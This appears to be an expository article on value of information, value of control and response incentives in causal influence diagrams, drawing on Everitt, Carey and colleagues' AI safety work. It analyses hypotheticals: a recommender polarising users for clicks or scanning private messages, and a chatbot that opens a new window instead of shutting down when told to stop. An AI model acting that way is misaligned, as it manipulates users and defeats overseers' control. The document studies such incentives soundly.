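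The value of control could be negative, however, if the function that sets the variable could not depend on the variable's causes. In *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth describe an agent that may receive a report of a fire, can check for smoke, and then decides whether to call for help. Checking lowers its utility by 20. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If it had to produce or prevent smoke without knowing whether there was a fire, its best expected utility would fall to −23.2, because smoke would no longer be evidence of fire.

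If the agent could see whether there was a fire before it set the smoke, its expected utility would rise to −2.0. Almost all of this improvement would come from the agent remembering what it saw and calling for help exactly when there is a fire, rather than from setting the smoke. Poole and Mackworth conclude that an analyst must specify what information comes with the control.

For a variable with no causes in the diagram, control is worth at least as much as information. Let V(x) be the decision-maker's best attainable expected utility when X has the value x. Because X has no causes, V(x) is the same whether she observes x or a wizard sets it. The clairvoyant gives her the average of V(x) over the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and the wizard gives her the largest V(x):

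Σ P(x) × V(x) ≤ max V(x).

Subtracting from both sides what she can expect without help gives VoI(X) ≤ VoC(X). For the user's taste at q = 0.6, the average is 1.2 and the maximum is 1.5.

Controlling X is worth the same as knowing it if the decision-maker does equally well under every value of X once she knows it. For example, a gambler wins a dollar if she correctly calls a fair coin. She is certain to win if a clairvoyant tells her the result or a wizard fixes it, so each is worth 50 cents. In Poole and Mackworth's example, a fire alarm may go off because someone has tampered with it. Controlling whether this happens is worth only slightly more than knowing whether it has, about 1.9 compared with 1.7.

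The inequality can fail for a variable that has causes. In the calorie example, physical activity makes the user's gym clothes dirty. The system would gain from seeing the clothes, since they are evidence of activity that the step count may have missed. Dirtying the clothes in some other way would not make the user fitter, so controlling them has no value.

### A wish without side effects

All these calculations assume a direct intervention, one that affects other variables only through its effect on X. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the assumption with W. W. Jacobs's 1902 horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a monkey's paw grants a man three wishes. He wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) also cites the story.

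In Shachter and Heckerman's diagram, the man's happiness depends on both his wealth and his family's safety. The value of controlling wealth is how much happier he would be if he were richer and his son were still alive. His wish also changed his family's safety, so the wish had a quite different value. Even a correct estimate of what wealth was worth to him could therefore have led him to a disastrous decision to use the paw.

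The same problem can arise with the 0.6 clicks for controlling the user's taste. Suppose the only way to give every user a taste for politics is to send them many political emails, which annoy them so much that they click half as often. The recommender would then average 0.75 clicks, fewer than the 0.9 it gets without the emails.

Matheson and Matheson treat both clairvoyants and wizards as intervening in the structure of a decision problem. They call an intervention without side effects "pure". A pure intervention may still be imperfect, so they also give each intervention a quality between 0 and 1. They warn that a perfect intervention may have a high value when a slightly imperfect one has little, which can lead an analyst to recommend the wrong action.

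The survey example shows how quickly value can fall as reliability falls. Turning a survey that is no better than a coin toss into a perfect one would be worth 0.3 clicks. Making it right 75 per cent of the time, halfway to perfect, would be worth only 0.075 clicks, a quarter as much. If the improved survey were right only 65 per cent of the time, the improvement would be worth nothing, because the recommender would still ignore the survey.

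The value of controlling X is the most that an action can be worth if it works only through X and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. A real action with other useful effects may be worth more.

### Controlling polarisation

The remaining uncertain variable in the recommender example is O, whether the user is polarised. Its only direct cause is the post, so its structural function is a rule that links posts to polarisation. With two posts and two possible values of O, there are four such rules. (A rule that also used chance would be a mixture of these four and could not do better than the best of them.) For each rule, the recommender chooses the post that earns more clicks at q = 0.6:

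| Rule for polarisation | Expected clicks from sport | Expected clicks from politics | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only politics polarises (the existing rule) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Neither post polarises | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both posts polarise | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Only sport polarises | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The best attainable result is 1.1 clicks, so controlling O is worth 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 clicks. Under the existing rule, the recommender has to show politics to get the 0.5 extra clicks from polarisation, although only 40 per cent of users prefer politics. If sport posts polarise too, it can show sport to everyone, match the taste of 60 per cent of users and still get the extra 0.5 clicks. The value of controlling O varies with q.

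Every user is therefore polarised both before and after the wizard's change. What changes is the post they see.

The value of do is also 0.2, because forcing O to 1 has the same effect as making both posts polarise. The condition that guarantees equality does not hold here, since the post affects clicks directly as well as through O. The two values are still equal because polarisation adds half a click whichever post the user sees, so O = 1 is best for both posts.

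Listing every rule soon becomes impractical. If a variable and its direct cause each have ten possible values, there are ten billion rules, not counting those that use chance. Shachter and Heckerman note that the tax example has a shortcut. What the woman keeps at one income does not depend on her tax bill at another, so an analyst can find the best bill for each income separately. With ten incomes and ten possible bills, this takes only a hundred comparisons. The shortcut does not work for a forecast, because the usefulness of forecasting "high" when demand is high depends on whether the forecast is also "high" when demand is low.

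### Checking models and finding new options

Shachter and Heckerman present the value of control as a form of sensitivity analysis, which helps a decision-maker validate a model while developing it. An analyst can compute the value for each uncertain variable and compare the results with what the client expects. If the value is large for a variable the client considers unimportant, the model may have a wrong number or a missing arrow, or the client may have overlooked something.

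Ezawa adds a related check, outcome sensitivity, which is the difference between the best and worst expected values across a variable's possible values. For the space mission, this is 100 − 10 = 90, while the value of information is 8 and the value of control is 44. A high outcome sensitivity means the variable matters to the result, even if learning its value in advance would help little.

The value of control also helps an analyst look for options that the client has not considered. Poole and Mackworth suggest using the value of controlling tampering to estimate how much security guards would be worth. Shachter and Heckerman calculate the value of controlling product quality, then consider a research and development programme that might improve it. They do the same for sales, with incentives that might increase them. They note that incentives may also affect profit directly, so the value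 of controlling sales would not be enough to decide whether to offer them. Lu and Druzdzel (2002) called the measure the value of intervention, and their paper's title links it to the "search for opportunities".

A high value of control is a reason to look for an action that would change the variable. An analyst who finds one adds it to the diagram as a new decision, with its cost and side effects, and solves the diagram again.

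## Reading the two values from a diagram

The calculations so far have required every number in the model, but an analyst who is still designing a system may have only the diagram. The arrows can be enough to show that a variable has no value of information, or no value of control, whatever the numbers are. The tests for both values use d-separation, a way of working out from the arrows which variables can carry information about which others.

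### Blocked and open paths

Information about one variable can bear on another only if a path joins them in the diagram. A path may follow arrows forwards or backwards, but it visits no node twice. Whether information gets through depends on what is already known and on how the arrows meet at each node along the way. They can meet in three ways:

- In a chain, the arrows run the same way through the middle node, as in exposure → infection → health. Knowing the middle node blocks the path, which is why exposure tells a person nothing more about her health once she knows whether she is infected.
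- In a fork, both arrows leave the middle node, as in gauge ← tank → journey. The gauge is evidence about whether the driver will complete her journey, but not if she already knows that the tank is full. Knowing the middle node again blocks the path.
- In a collider, both arrows enter the middle node, as in tampering → alarm ← fire. Tampering and fire are independent, so this path starts out blocked, and knowing the middle node opens it. If the alarm is ringing, news of a fire makes tampering less likely, because the fire already explains the noise. Knowing a descendant of the collider, such as whether people are leaving the building, also opens the path.

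A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains at least one chain or fork whose middle node is in the set, or at least one collider that is not in the set and has no descendant in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set whatever probabilities are assigned to the diagram. If it leaves any path open, the two variables are d-connected, and they are dependent given the set for at least some assignments of probabilities.

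### The test for value of information

To test whether a variable X can have value of information for a decision D, an analyst takes three steps:

1. Draw an information link from X to D, if there isn't one already.
2. Find the utility nodes downstream of D.
3. Check whether X is d-connected to any of them, given D and everything else the decision-maker observes.

If X is d-connected to such a node, the diagram admits value of information for X, meaning that X has value of information for some choice of numbers. Otherwise, X has none for any choice of numbers.

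The decision D belongs among the known variables because the decision-maker considers each choice in turn and asks whether X would help her predict its utility. The other observations belong there because X may add no information beyond them. In the holiday example, the forecast is d-connected to the woman's satisfaction through the path forecast ← weather → satisfaction. If she could also see what the weather will be, that would block the path and make the forecast useless. Utility nodes that are not downstream of D don't count, because her decision cannot affect them.

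The test, like the formula for value of information, applies only to variables that the decision does not affect. In the two-post recommender, the only such variable is the user's taste, T, which has a direct arrow to clicks. This path has no middle node, so nothing can block it, and the diagram therefore admits value of information for T.

### The minimal reduction and the test for value of control

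An observation that fails the test is called nonrequisite, and an optimal policy need not depend on it. Deleting the information links from all such observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram.

The deletions save computation because the smaller set of policies still contains an optimal one and is exponentially easier to search (Carey, 2024, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*). For example, a decision with two options and ten yes-or-no observations has 2^1024 deterministic policies, and dropping one observation reduces that number to 2^512.

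The test for value of control also uses the minimal reduction. A diagram admits value of control for a non-decision variable if, in the minimal reduction, a directed path runs from that variable to a utility node. A directed path follows every arrow forwards. A utility node counts as having a path to itself, since setting it directly could raise utility.

Shachter's earlier test requires only a directed path from X to utility in the full diagram, so it can miss cases where control is worthless. This happens if the only such path runs through an observation that an optimal policy can ignore. A wizard who changes X changes what the decision-maker sees, but the decision-maker gains nothing, because she could do equally well without the observation both before and after the change.

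### The grade predictor

Everitt and colleagues apply both tests to a university that uses a model to predict new students' grades. In their diagram, a chain of arrows runs from race to high school, then to education, grade and finally accuracy, which is the utility node. The decision is the predicted grade, which also has an arrow to accuracy. The model sees each student's gender and high school, so information links run from both to the predicted grade. They assume that gender has no effect on education or grades.

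For high school, the known variables are the predicted grade and gender. The path high school → education → grade → accuracy contains neither of them and has no colliders, so it is open. High school therefore admits value of information.

The test for gender treats the predicted grade and high school as known. Gender's only arrow goes to the predicted grade, so every path from gender passes through it. One path continues to accuracy. The predicted grade is the middle of a chain on this path, so knowing it blocks the path. The other path goes backwards along the information link to high school, then through education and grade to accuracy. Here the predicted grade is a collider, so knowing it lets information through. But high school is the middle of a fork, so knowing high school blocks this path too, and gender fails the test.

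The minimal reduction deletes the link from gender to the predicted grade and keeps the link from high school. Gender then has no arrows leaving it, so it has no value of control either. Shachter's older test could not rule out value of control for gender, because the full diagram contains the directed path gender → predicted grade → accuracy.

Race has no value of information, since high school is already an input to the model and blocks the path from race to grades. But a directed path from race to accuracy survives in the minimal reduction, so race admits value of control. So do high school, education and grade, which lie on the same path. Control over any of them could make grades easier to predict, for instance if every student went to a school where everyone gets the same grade.

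### The content recommender

Everitt and colleagues' recommender is more detailed than the two-post version. It has access only to a model of the user's original opinions. Arrows run from her original opinions to this model and to her influenced opinions, which are the ones she holds after seeing the posts. An information link runs from the model to the decision, which is the choice of posts. The posts affect her influenced opinions and her clicks, and her influenced opinions affect her clicks.

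Knowing the posts blocks any path that runs from the model through the decision to clicks. The path model ← original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks is still open, because it has a fork at the original opinions and a chain at the influenced opinions, and neither of these nodes is known. The link from the model therefore stays. It is the only information link, so the minimal reduction is the same as the original diagram.

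In this diagram, every variable other than the decision has a directed path to clicks, so each admits value of control. This includes the user's original opinions, even though no arrow enters that node and the recommender cannot change it.

The model of the user's opinions affects clicks only through the choice of posts. Controlling it can still be valuable, because a wizard could make it more accurate, just as controlling the survey answer in the two-post example was worth 0.18 clicks. If the recommender could also see the original opinions, the model would add no information. The analyst would then delete the link from the model to the choice of posts, and controlling the model would have no value.

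| Diagram | Variable | Admits value of information? | Admits value of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade predictor | Race | No | Yes |
| | Gender | No | No |
| | High school | Yes | Yes |
| | Education | Yes | Yes |
| | Grade | Yes | Yes |
| | Accuracy | Downstream of the decision | Yes |
| Content recommender | Original opinions | Yes | Yes |
| | Model of opinions | Yes | Yes |
| | Influenced opinions | Downstream of the decision | Yes |
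| | Clicks | Downstream of the decision | Yes |

### Soundness and completeness

A graphical test is sound if every value it rules out is zero for all choices of numbers that fit the diagram. It is complete if every value it does not rule out is positive for at least one such choice. No test that uses only the arrows can do better than a test that is both sound and complete. Everitt and colleagues prove that both of their tests are sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision.

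The soundness of the information test was already known and follows from d-separation. If X is independent of the relevant utility given the decision and the other observations, a policy that ignores X can do as well as any other. D-connection does not establish completeness in the same way, because it guarantees only that utility depends on X for some setting of the model's parameters, and that dependence may not affect which decision is best. For example, if users click half a time more on average in the evening, whichever post they see, the time of day is evidence about clicks but does not help the recommender choose a post. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen overlooked this gap in an attempted proof of completeness published in 1999.

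Everitt and colleagues show how to choose numbers that give X a positive value in any diagram that passes the test. Their method is easiest to see when the open path from X to utility contains a collider, as in X → C ← S → U. The decision-maker observes X and C but not S. Let X and S be fair coin tosses, and let C show whether they match. She scores 1 if her choice matches S and −1 if it does not. If she observes only C, S is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so her expected score is 0. With both X and C, she can work out S and score 1 every time. Observing X is therefore worth 1, although X alone gives no information about S.

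The proof for value of control has two cases. If the directed path from X to utility avoids the decision, each variable along it copies the one before, so changing X from 0 to 1 directly raises utility by 1. If the path goes through the decision, X initially makes an observation uninformative, and changing X helps by giving the decision-maker better information.

Passing a graphical test is much weaker evidence than failing one because of how completeness is defined. Suppose the university predicts only whether each student will pass, and half the students come from each of two schools. If 90 per cent pass from one school and 30 per cent from the other, a model given the school is right 80 per cent of the time, and a model without it is right 60 per cent of the time. If the pass rates are 90 and 60 per cent, the best prediction is a pass for everyone, so knowing the school adds no value.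 The diagram is the same in both cases and admits value of information for high school, but high school has that value only in the first case.

The two-post diagram also admits value of control for O at any q, but the amount depends on q. Controlling O is worth 2q − 1 clicks when q is between 0.5 and 0.75, and 0.5 clicks when q is higher. When q is 0.5 or less, it is worth nothing, because a politics post already polarises the user and matches her taste at least as often as a sport post would.

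If a variable fails one of the tests, it is guaranteed to lack the corresponding value, but only if the diagram is right. A missing arrow represents the assumption that one variable has no direct effect on another. If gender did affect grades, the diagram would need an arrow from gender to grade. This would open the path gender → grade → accuracy, and gender could then have both value of information and value of control.

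### Why the arrows must be causal

Two diagrams can fit exactly the same probabilities and still give different values of control. In the two-post recommender, the user ends up polarised exactly when she sees a politics post, so an analyst could calculate clicks from the post and her taste alone and draw a diagram with no arrow from O to U. Whatever policy the recommender follows, this diagram gives the same probabilities for posts, tastes, polarisation and clicks as the original. But it has no directed path from O to utility, so controlling O is worth nothing, compared with 0.2 clicks at q = 0.6 in the original diagram.

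Records of posts and clicks could not show which diagram is right. Someone would have to polarise users by other means and see whether they clicked more.

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues give a similar pair of diagrams, only one of which has the arrow from X to utility. They point out that both satisfy the weaker causal requirement in Heckerman and Shachter's work, because everything that responds to the decision lies downstream of it. Another pair differs only in the direction of the arrow between X and Y, two variables that always have the same value. A wizard who sets Y can affect utility through X only if the arrow runs from Y to X.

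The information test works even if the diagram's arrows are not causal. Observing a variable does not change its mechanism, so the value of observing it depends only on the probabilities under each policy. In both versions of the two-post diagram, knowing the user's taste is worth 0.3 clicks.

### Several decisions

Many systems make a series of decisions, each of which may affect what the system sees next. An analyst can sometimes reduce the series to a single decision by assuming fixed policies for the later ones. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead extends the information test to several decisions at once.

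Their result covers soluble diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each one can be chosen without knowing which rules the earlier ones followed. This is always possible if the decision-maker remembers all her past decisions and observations, or forgets only those that are no longer useful.

When a diagram has several decisions, the analyst has to delete useless links one at a time, because each deletion can make another link useless. Suppose a recommender sees a user's taste and writes itself a note, then later sees both the note and her taste when it picks a post. At first, the link from her taste to the note passes the test, because the note might affect the post and so affect clicks. But the recommender can already see her taste when it picks the post, so the note adds no information, and the analyst deletes the link from the note to the post. The note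 then cannot affect clicks, so the link from her taste to the note fails the test too.

Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved that it is sound. They also showed that the order of deletions does not affect the final diagram. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved that the procedure is complete for uncertain variables, meaning that if the link from such a variable survives, observing it has positive value for some choice of numbers.

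The proof for multiple decisions could not simply reuse the single-decision method, because a later decision may make up for information missing at an earlier one. Suppose X is randomly 0 or 1, and its value is available at both an early decision A and a later decision B. If the score depends only on whether B equals X, it does not matter whether X is available at A, because B can be set equal to X whatever is chosen at A.

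Van Merwijk and colleagues avoid this problem by giving B a second task. In a simple version, two coins numbered 0 and 1 are hidden, and A chooses which one B will see. B then names a coin and says how it landed. It gets one point if it is right about how the coin landed and another if the coin's number equals X. B can be certain only about the coin it saw, so the two are sure of both points only if A shows B coin number X. If A cannot see X, they can average at most 1.75 points. For longer series of decisions, the proof nests such tasks inside one another.

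The test is not complete when the information is a decision the person made earlier. Suppose someone chooses a number twice and wins if both choices match. The procedure keeps the link from the first choice to the second, but she does not need to remember the first number, since she can plan to choose seven both times.

In one application, van Merwijk and colleagues analyse a system that receives a suggested action from a human before each of its own actions. The procedure keeps the links from the suggestions, so the suggestions can be worth observing. This formalises a 2017 claim by Smitha Milli and colleagues that such a system can learn about its reward from a human's orders. Van Merwijk and colleagues added the procedure to PyCID, an open-source program for analysing these diagrams. They left value of control in diagrams with several decisions to future work.

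Less is known about insoluble diagrams, where the best rule for each decision can depend on the rules for the others. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give an example with a coin. One decision-maker sees how it landed and sends a signal. Another sees only the signal and guesses how the coin landed, and they both win if the guess is right. The guesser cannot choose the best rule without knowing the signaller's code, since a raised left hand could mean heads or tails. With the signal they can win every time, and without it only half the time, so observing an earlier decision is valuable here, unlike in the number game.

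Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a sound test for insoluble diagrams in 2020. It can rule out value only when several conditions hold, and no one had shown that all of them are needed. Carey and colleagues examine one condition, which requires, roughly, that someone who knows the decisions and the remaining observations would learn nothing more about utility from the rules behind the decisions. The condition fails in the coin example because a guess of heads is evidence about the coin only to someone who knows how the guesser reads the signals.

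They prove that if this condition fails for every observation in a diagram, then every observation has positive value for some choice of numbers. The result also requires that each decision can affect utility and that each observation passes the basic d-separation test.

Carey and colleagues could not prove the same for the remaining conditions, because information can reach a decision by indirect routes. In one diagram, they found numbers for which an observation raises the best expected utility from 10.95 to 10.99, partly by adding noise so that other variables could not reliably pass on the hidden value. But when they added two more decisions to the diagram, the same approach gave the observation no value. The added decisions could agree when the hidden value was 0 and differ when it was 1, so a later decision could recover the value without observing it directly. They think a complete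 test for insoluble diagrams will need new ideas to deal with this kind of encoding.

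## Why value of information does not show what a decision responds to

A pilot whose altimeter has broken beyond repair would gain from knowing her altitude, but she cannot respond to it. Carey and colleagues use this example in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* to criticise an earlier proposal that an agent has an "observation incentive" for any variable with positive value of information. They argue that this overstates the incentives that shape a policy, because it includes information the agent cannot get.

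Suppose a plane is too low one time in ten. Climbing loses 1 unit of utility in fuel. Staying level loses 100 units if the plane is too low and nothing otherwise. A pilot with a broken altimeter, who does not know her altitude, should always climb, since staying level would lose 10 units on average. With a working altimeter, she would climb only when the plane was too low, for an average loss of 0.1. Knowing the altitude is therefore worth 0.9 units, even though the pilot with the broken altimeter climbs whatever her altitude is.

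### Adding a click history

The same is true of the two-post recommender at q = 0.6. Knowing the user's taste, T, would be worth 0.3 clicks, but the optimal policy shows everyone the politics post, so a user whose taste changed from politics to sport would still get it.

Now suppose the designers give the recommender a click history, H, which always matches the user's taste. The diagram gains an arrow from T to H and an information link from H to D. The optimal policy is to show sport to users with a history of sport and politics to the rest, which averages 1.2 clicks. The choice of post follows T exactly, but because H already reveals T, the value of knowing T has fallen from 0.3 to zero.

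An analyst could instead ask how much the recommender would lose without something it already observes. An observation is material if removing it would lower the maximum expected utility the recommender can attain. The click history is material, because removing it would lower that maximum by 0.3 clicks. But the recommender does not observe the user's taste, T, so there is no link from T to remove.

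Materiality can also miss observations that duplicate each other. If the recommender has two identical logs of the user's clicks, it can lose either one without getting fewer clicks, so neither is material, although the post still follows the user's taste. Carey therefore defines materiality for sets of observations as well as single ones. The two logs together are material, because losing both would reduce clicks by 0.3.

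### Race in the grade predictor

The same mismatch arises in the university's grade predictor, where race affects grades only through the student's high school. In the earlier example, two equally large schools, here called North High and South High, have pass rates of 90 and 30 per cent. Half the students belong to racial group A and half to group B. North High takes 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

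A model that sees each student's high school predicts a pass for students from North and a fail for students from South, and is right 80 per cent of the time. Race has no value of information for this model. Yet its policy, the only optimal one, predicts a pass for 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. If some students' race had been different, they would have gone to the other school and received the other prediction.

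If the university hides the high school from the model, the model has no useful input, so it predicts a pass for everyone and is right 60 per cent of the time. But 78 per cent of group A pass, compared with 42 per cent of group B, so a model that knew race would predict a pass for A and a fail for B, and would be right 68 per cent of the time. Knowing race would therefore raise accuracy by 8 percentage points, even though the original model's predictions cannot respond to race.

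### Response incentives

Everitt and colleagues point out that a material observation both provides useful information and influences optimal decisions. Value of information extends the first idea to variables the agent does not observe. They introduced the response incentive to extend the second.

Their definition uses the random background terms of a causal model, written together as ε. Once the policy is fixed, these terms determine everything that happens, including the decision, D(ε). Let D_x(ε) be the decision that the same policy would make, with the same background terms, if someone forced the variable X to the value x. The policy responds to X if

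D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε), for at least one value x and one setting ε.

There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. For example, when the policy can use the click history, forcing a sports fan's taste to politics changes her history, and so every optimal policy shows her a different post. Without the history, the forced change has no effect on the post.

An analyst measures the value of information by giving the decision-maker a new observation and letting her choose a new policy to suit it. But to test whether a decision responds to a variable, the analyst fixes the policy before changing the variable. In an introduction to the subject on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe such changes as interventions that the agent cannot adapt its policy to.

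A decision can respond even to a variable whose value never changes. Suppose the click history works only while a server is on, and the server is always on. Learning that it is on would be worth nothing. But if someone switched it off, every user's history would be blank, so the recommender could no longer tell users apart and some would get a different post. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the server.

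### The graphical test

A diagram's minimal reduction is the diagram without the information links that can never improve the decision. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if this reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision.

Soundness holds because some optimal policy uses only the links that survive in the minimal reduction. If those links form no directed path from X to the decision, changing X cannot change what that policy does. The completeness proof uses a model in which X works like the server. X is normally on and passes a useful signal to the decision, and switching X off erases the signal.

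The test for value of information looks for a path between X and utility, and parts of that path can run against the arrows. A decision can respond to X only if there is a path from X to the decision that follows the arrows. In the grade predictor, the path race → high school → predicted grade remains in the minimal reduction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race. It admits none on gender, because the minimal reduction removes the link from gender to the predicted grade. If the university hides the high school from the predictor, the path from race is removed too.

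Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the test with the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and checking whether his newspaper has arrived. His decision responds to the forecast and, through it, to the weather. It does not respond to the newspaper, which he can see but has no use for. It cannot respond to the groundwater level, because no path of arrows leads from the groundwater to his decision.

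Like the test for value of control, this test works only if the arrows are causal. Suppose the user's past clicks formed her taste, so the arrow runs from H to T instead. Her taste and click history still always match, and the post still matches her taste every time. But changing her taste by other means would not change her click history, so she would get the same post. Only the original diagram has a response incentive on T, although both diagrams would produce identical records.

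### Counterfactual fairness

Response incentives correspond closely to a definition of fairness that Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute, such as race, if changing a person's attribute would not change the probability of any decision about her. In symbols, for a person with attribute s and observations o,

P(D_s′ = d | o, s) = P(D = d | o, s),

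for every decision d, every alternative attribute s′ and every combination of o and s that can occur.

To calculate the left side, an analyst first uses what is known about the person to update the probabilities of the background terms, then changes her attribute and works out the new probability of each decision. For a student from group A who went to North High, the model that sees schools is certain to predict a pass. Only 20 per cent of students would go to North if they belonged to group B, compared with 80 per cent if they belonged to group A. So if she had belonged to group B, the probability that she would still have gone to North and been predicted to pass is at most 0.2/0.8, or one in four, rather than one, which makes the model counterfactually unfair.

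The probability could be anywhere from zero to one in four, depending on where the same student would have gone to school in each of two situations, though she can only be in one of them. Carey acknowledges that response incentives rely on such comparisons. An analyst can often rule out a response from the arrows alone, but measuring a response's strength would take further assumptions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. The "only if" direction is straightforward. If some optimal policy does not respond to race, changing a person's race never changes its decision, so the probability of each decision stays the same and the policy is fair.

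The proof of the other direction must handle random policies, because a random policy can respond to race and still be fair. Suppose half the students from each school pass, so every prediction is equally good. A model tosses a coin for each student, and predicts a pass on heads for students from North and on tails for students from South. For any given toss, moving a student to the other school would flip her prediction, but her probability of a predicted pass is one half at either school. The theorem still holds, because an optimal policy can only randomise between options that are equally good. The model could predict a pass for everyone without losing accuracy, and this policy does not respond to race. The general proof uses the same idea to turn any fair optimal policy into one that does not respond to race.

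Kusner and colleagues had shown that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if a directed path runs from the attribute to the decision. By this criterion, both race and gender could be sources of unfairness in the grade predictor, since the model sees gender directly. The theorem shows that unfairness with respect to race can result from accurate prediction, but that a model can be optimal without using gender.

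A model's predictions may still depend on gender when there is no response incentive. If a third school had a pass rate of exactly 50 per cent, a model could predict passes for its female students and fails for its male students without losing any accuracy. The absence of a response incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal policy is fair, and training might produce a different one.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the response incentive on race by hiding the high school from the model. With the pass rates above, this would cut accuracy from 80 to 60 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on whether predicting from schools is unfair. Carey describes a similar dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected at a higher rate because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Silvia Chiappa argued in 2019 that the college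 was not unfair, since the applicants had freely chosen their departments. Her approach, path-specific fairness, requires an analyst to decide first which causal paths from the attribute to the decision are unfair.

Carey and colleagues consider avoiding that judgement by calling an incentive unfair only if the attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. Their example is a model that predicts car accidents from a driver's address and marital status. Race can have a response incentive because it influences where people live, but it has no value of information because the address already contains everything race could reveal about recorded accidents. Age has value of information because it affects accidents, but it has no response incentive because the model receives no information about it. An optimal model can ignore marital status. None of the three meets both conditions,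 so the combined test finds no incentive to be unfair.

The grade predictor would also pass the combined test for unfairness towards race, whether or not the high school is one of its inputs. That result is reasonable if school and address are legitimate grounds for a prediction. If they are not, the test misses the problem, because any input passes if it is informative enough to make race redundant.

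### Responses that designers want

Designers sometimes want a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that a person can switch off, which should respond when she tells it to stop.

However, the incentive is not enough to make the system obey. Carey discusses a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. When a user asks it to stop, it might shut down, or it might open a new window and carry on. A chatbot that always opens a new window when asked to stop is responding to the request as much as one that shuts down. The request may have positive value of information for the chatbot, because it indicates that the user is about to leave. Carey therefore defines obedience separately, as shutting down when told to, and notes that many safety questions depend on exactly how one variable responds to another.

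### Finding out as an action

Value of information also cannot show that a system will influence a variable, because it applies only to variables that the decision cannot affect. In the two-post recommender, the designers are worried about O, whether the user ends up polarised. Value of information does not apply to O, because the decision can affect it, but does apply to the user's taste, which the recommender cannot change.

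A high value of information also does not mean that the system will seek information. As with the survey, the analyst has to add that choice to the model.

Suppose the recommender can first choose whether to ask the user what she likes. If it asks, it gets a truthful answer but loses c clicks because the question annoys her. If it does not ask, the answer is blank. The new diagram has a decision node for asking, with arrows to the answer and to clicks. It also has an arrow from the user's taste to the answer and an information link from the answer to the choice of post.

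A truthful answer is worth 0.3 clicks, so the recommender should ask if c, the penalty for asking, is less than 0.3. At c = 0.1 every optimal policy asks and the post follows the user's taste, whereas at c = 0.5 no optimal policy asks and everyone gets politics, even though the diagram has the same arrows in both cases. Carey handles this by defining the response incentive at one decision while holding the policy at the other decisions fixed. At c = 0.5 there is no response incentive on taste under any optimal policy, but there would be one if the recommender had to ask.

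The value of information moves the other way. At c = 0.1, being told T would save the recommender only the 0.1 clicks it loses by asking. At c = 0.5, the recommender would not ask, so being told T would gain it the full 0.3 clicks. The fewer clicks the recommender loses by asking what a user likes, the less it would gain from being told, and the more likely it is to ask and act on the answer.

An analyst also cannot tell from the value of information which method the system would use. Suppose the recommender could learn the same thing by scanning the user's private messages, with a loss of 0.02 clicks. The optimal policy would then scan the messages instead of asking, unless the designers had included a penalty for scanning. An analyst can predict this only if the diagram includes the scan as an option.

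An investigation may have effects besides revealing information. Suppose the recommender can run a political quiz that reveals the user's taste but also polarises her, whichever post she sees next. Every user is then polarised and gets a post that matches her taste, for an average of 1.5 clicks before subtracting the cost of the quiz. That is 0.6 more than with no investigation, but only half of the gain comes from information, and the other half comes from polarising the sport fans.

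### Access and proxies

The value of information is still a useful warning about what a system would do with more access. For the pilot, a value of 0.9 is a reason to fit a second altimeter. The value of 0.3 correctly predicted that the recommender would use a click history and how much it would gain from it.

This matters most when designers have hidden a variable on purpose. Everitt and colleagues note that a system may regain access to a sensitive attribute through an unexpected correlation with one of its inputs, and that checking the value of information can reveal the danger early. Suppose the university has hidden the high school and later adds each student's postcode, which is related to grades only through race. How the model uses the postcode depends on how reliably it indicates race:

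| Informative input | Accuracy of the best policy | Further gain from knowing race | Does every optimal policy respond to race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 80% | None | Yes |
| None | 60% | 8 points | No |
| Postcode that indicates race correctly 75% of the time | 60% | 8 points | No |
| Postcode that indicates race correctly 90% of the time | 64.4% | 3.6 points | Yes |

The model starts to use the postcode once the postcode indicates race correctly more than about 78 per cent of the time. Below that, most students pass in both kinds of postcode, so the best prediction is that everyone passes. When the high school is hidden, a proxy that is related to grades only through race can add at most the 8 points that race itself adds. If the model already sees the high school, such a proxy cannot improve its predictions.

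These calculations work only if the analyst has already identified the proxy and drawn it in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues say that it is still an open question when a system has an incentive to use one variable as a proxy for another, and that value of information and response incentives provide only clues.

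## Why value of control does not show what an agent will influence

Suppose a chess program scores 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and has a 70% chance of winning from its present position. If it could make its opponent resign, its expected score would rise from 0.7 to 1, so control of the resignation is worth 0.3. But the program can only move its pieces, and no move forces an opponent to resign. If the program had only a 10% chance of winning, the same control would be worth 0.9, even though the opponent would have less reason to resign.

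### Variables out of reach

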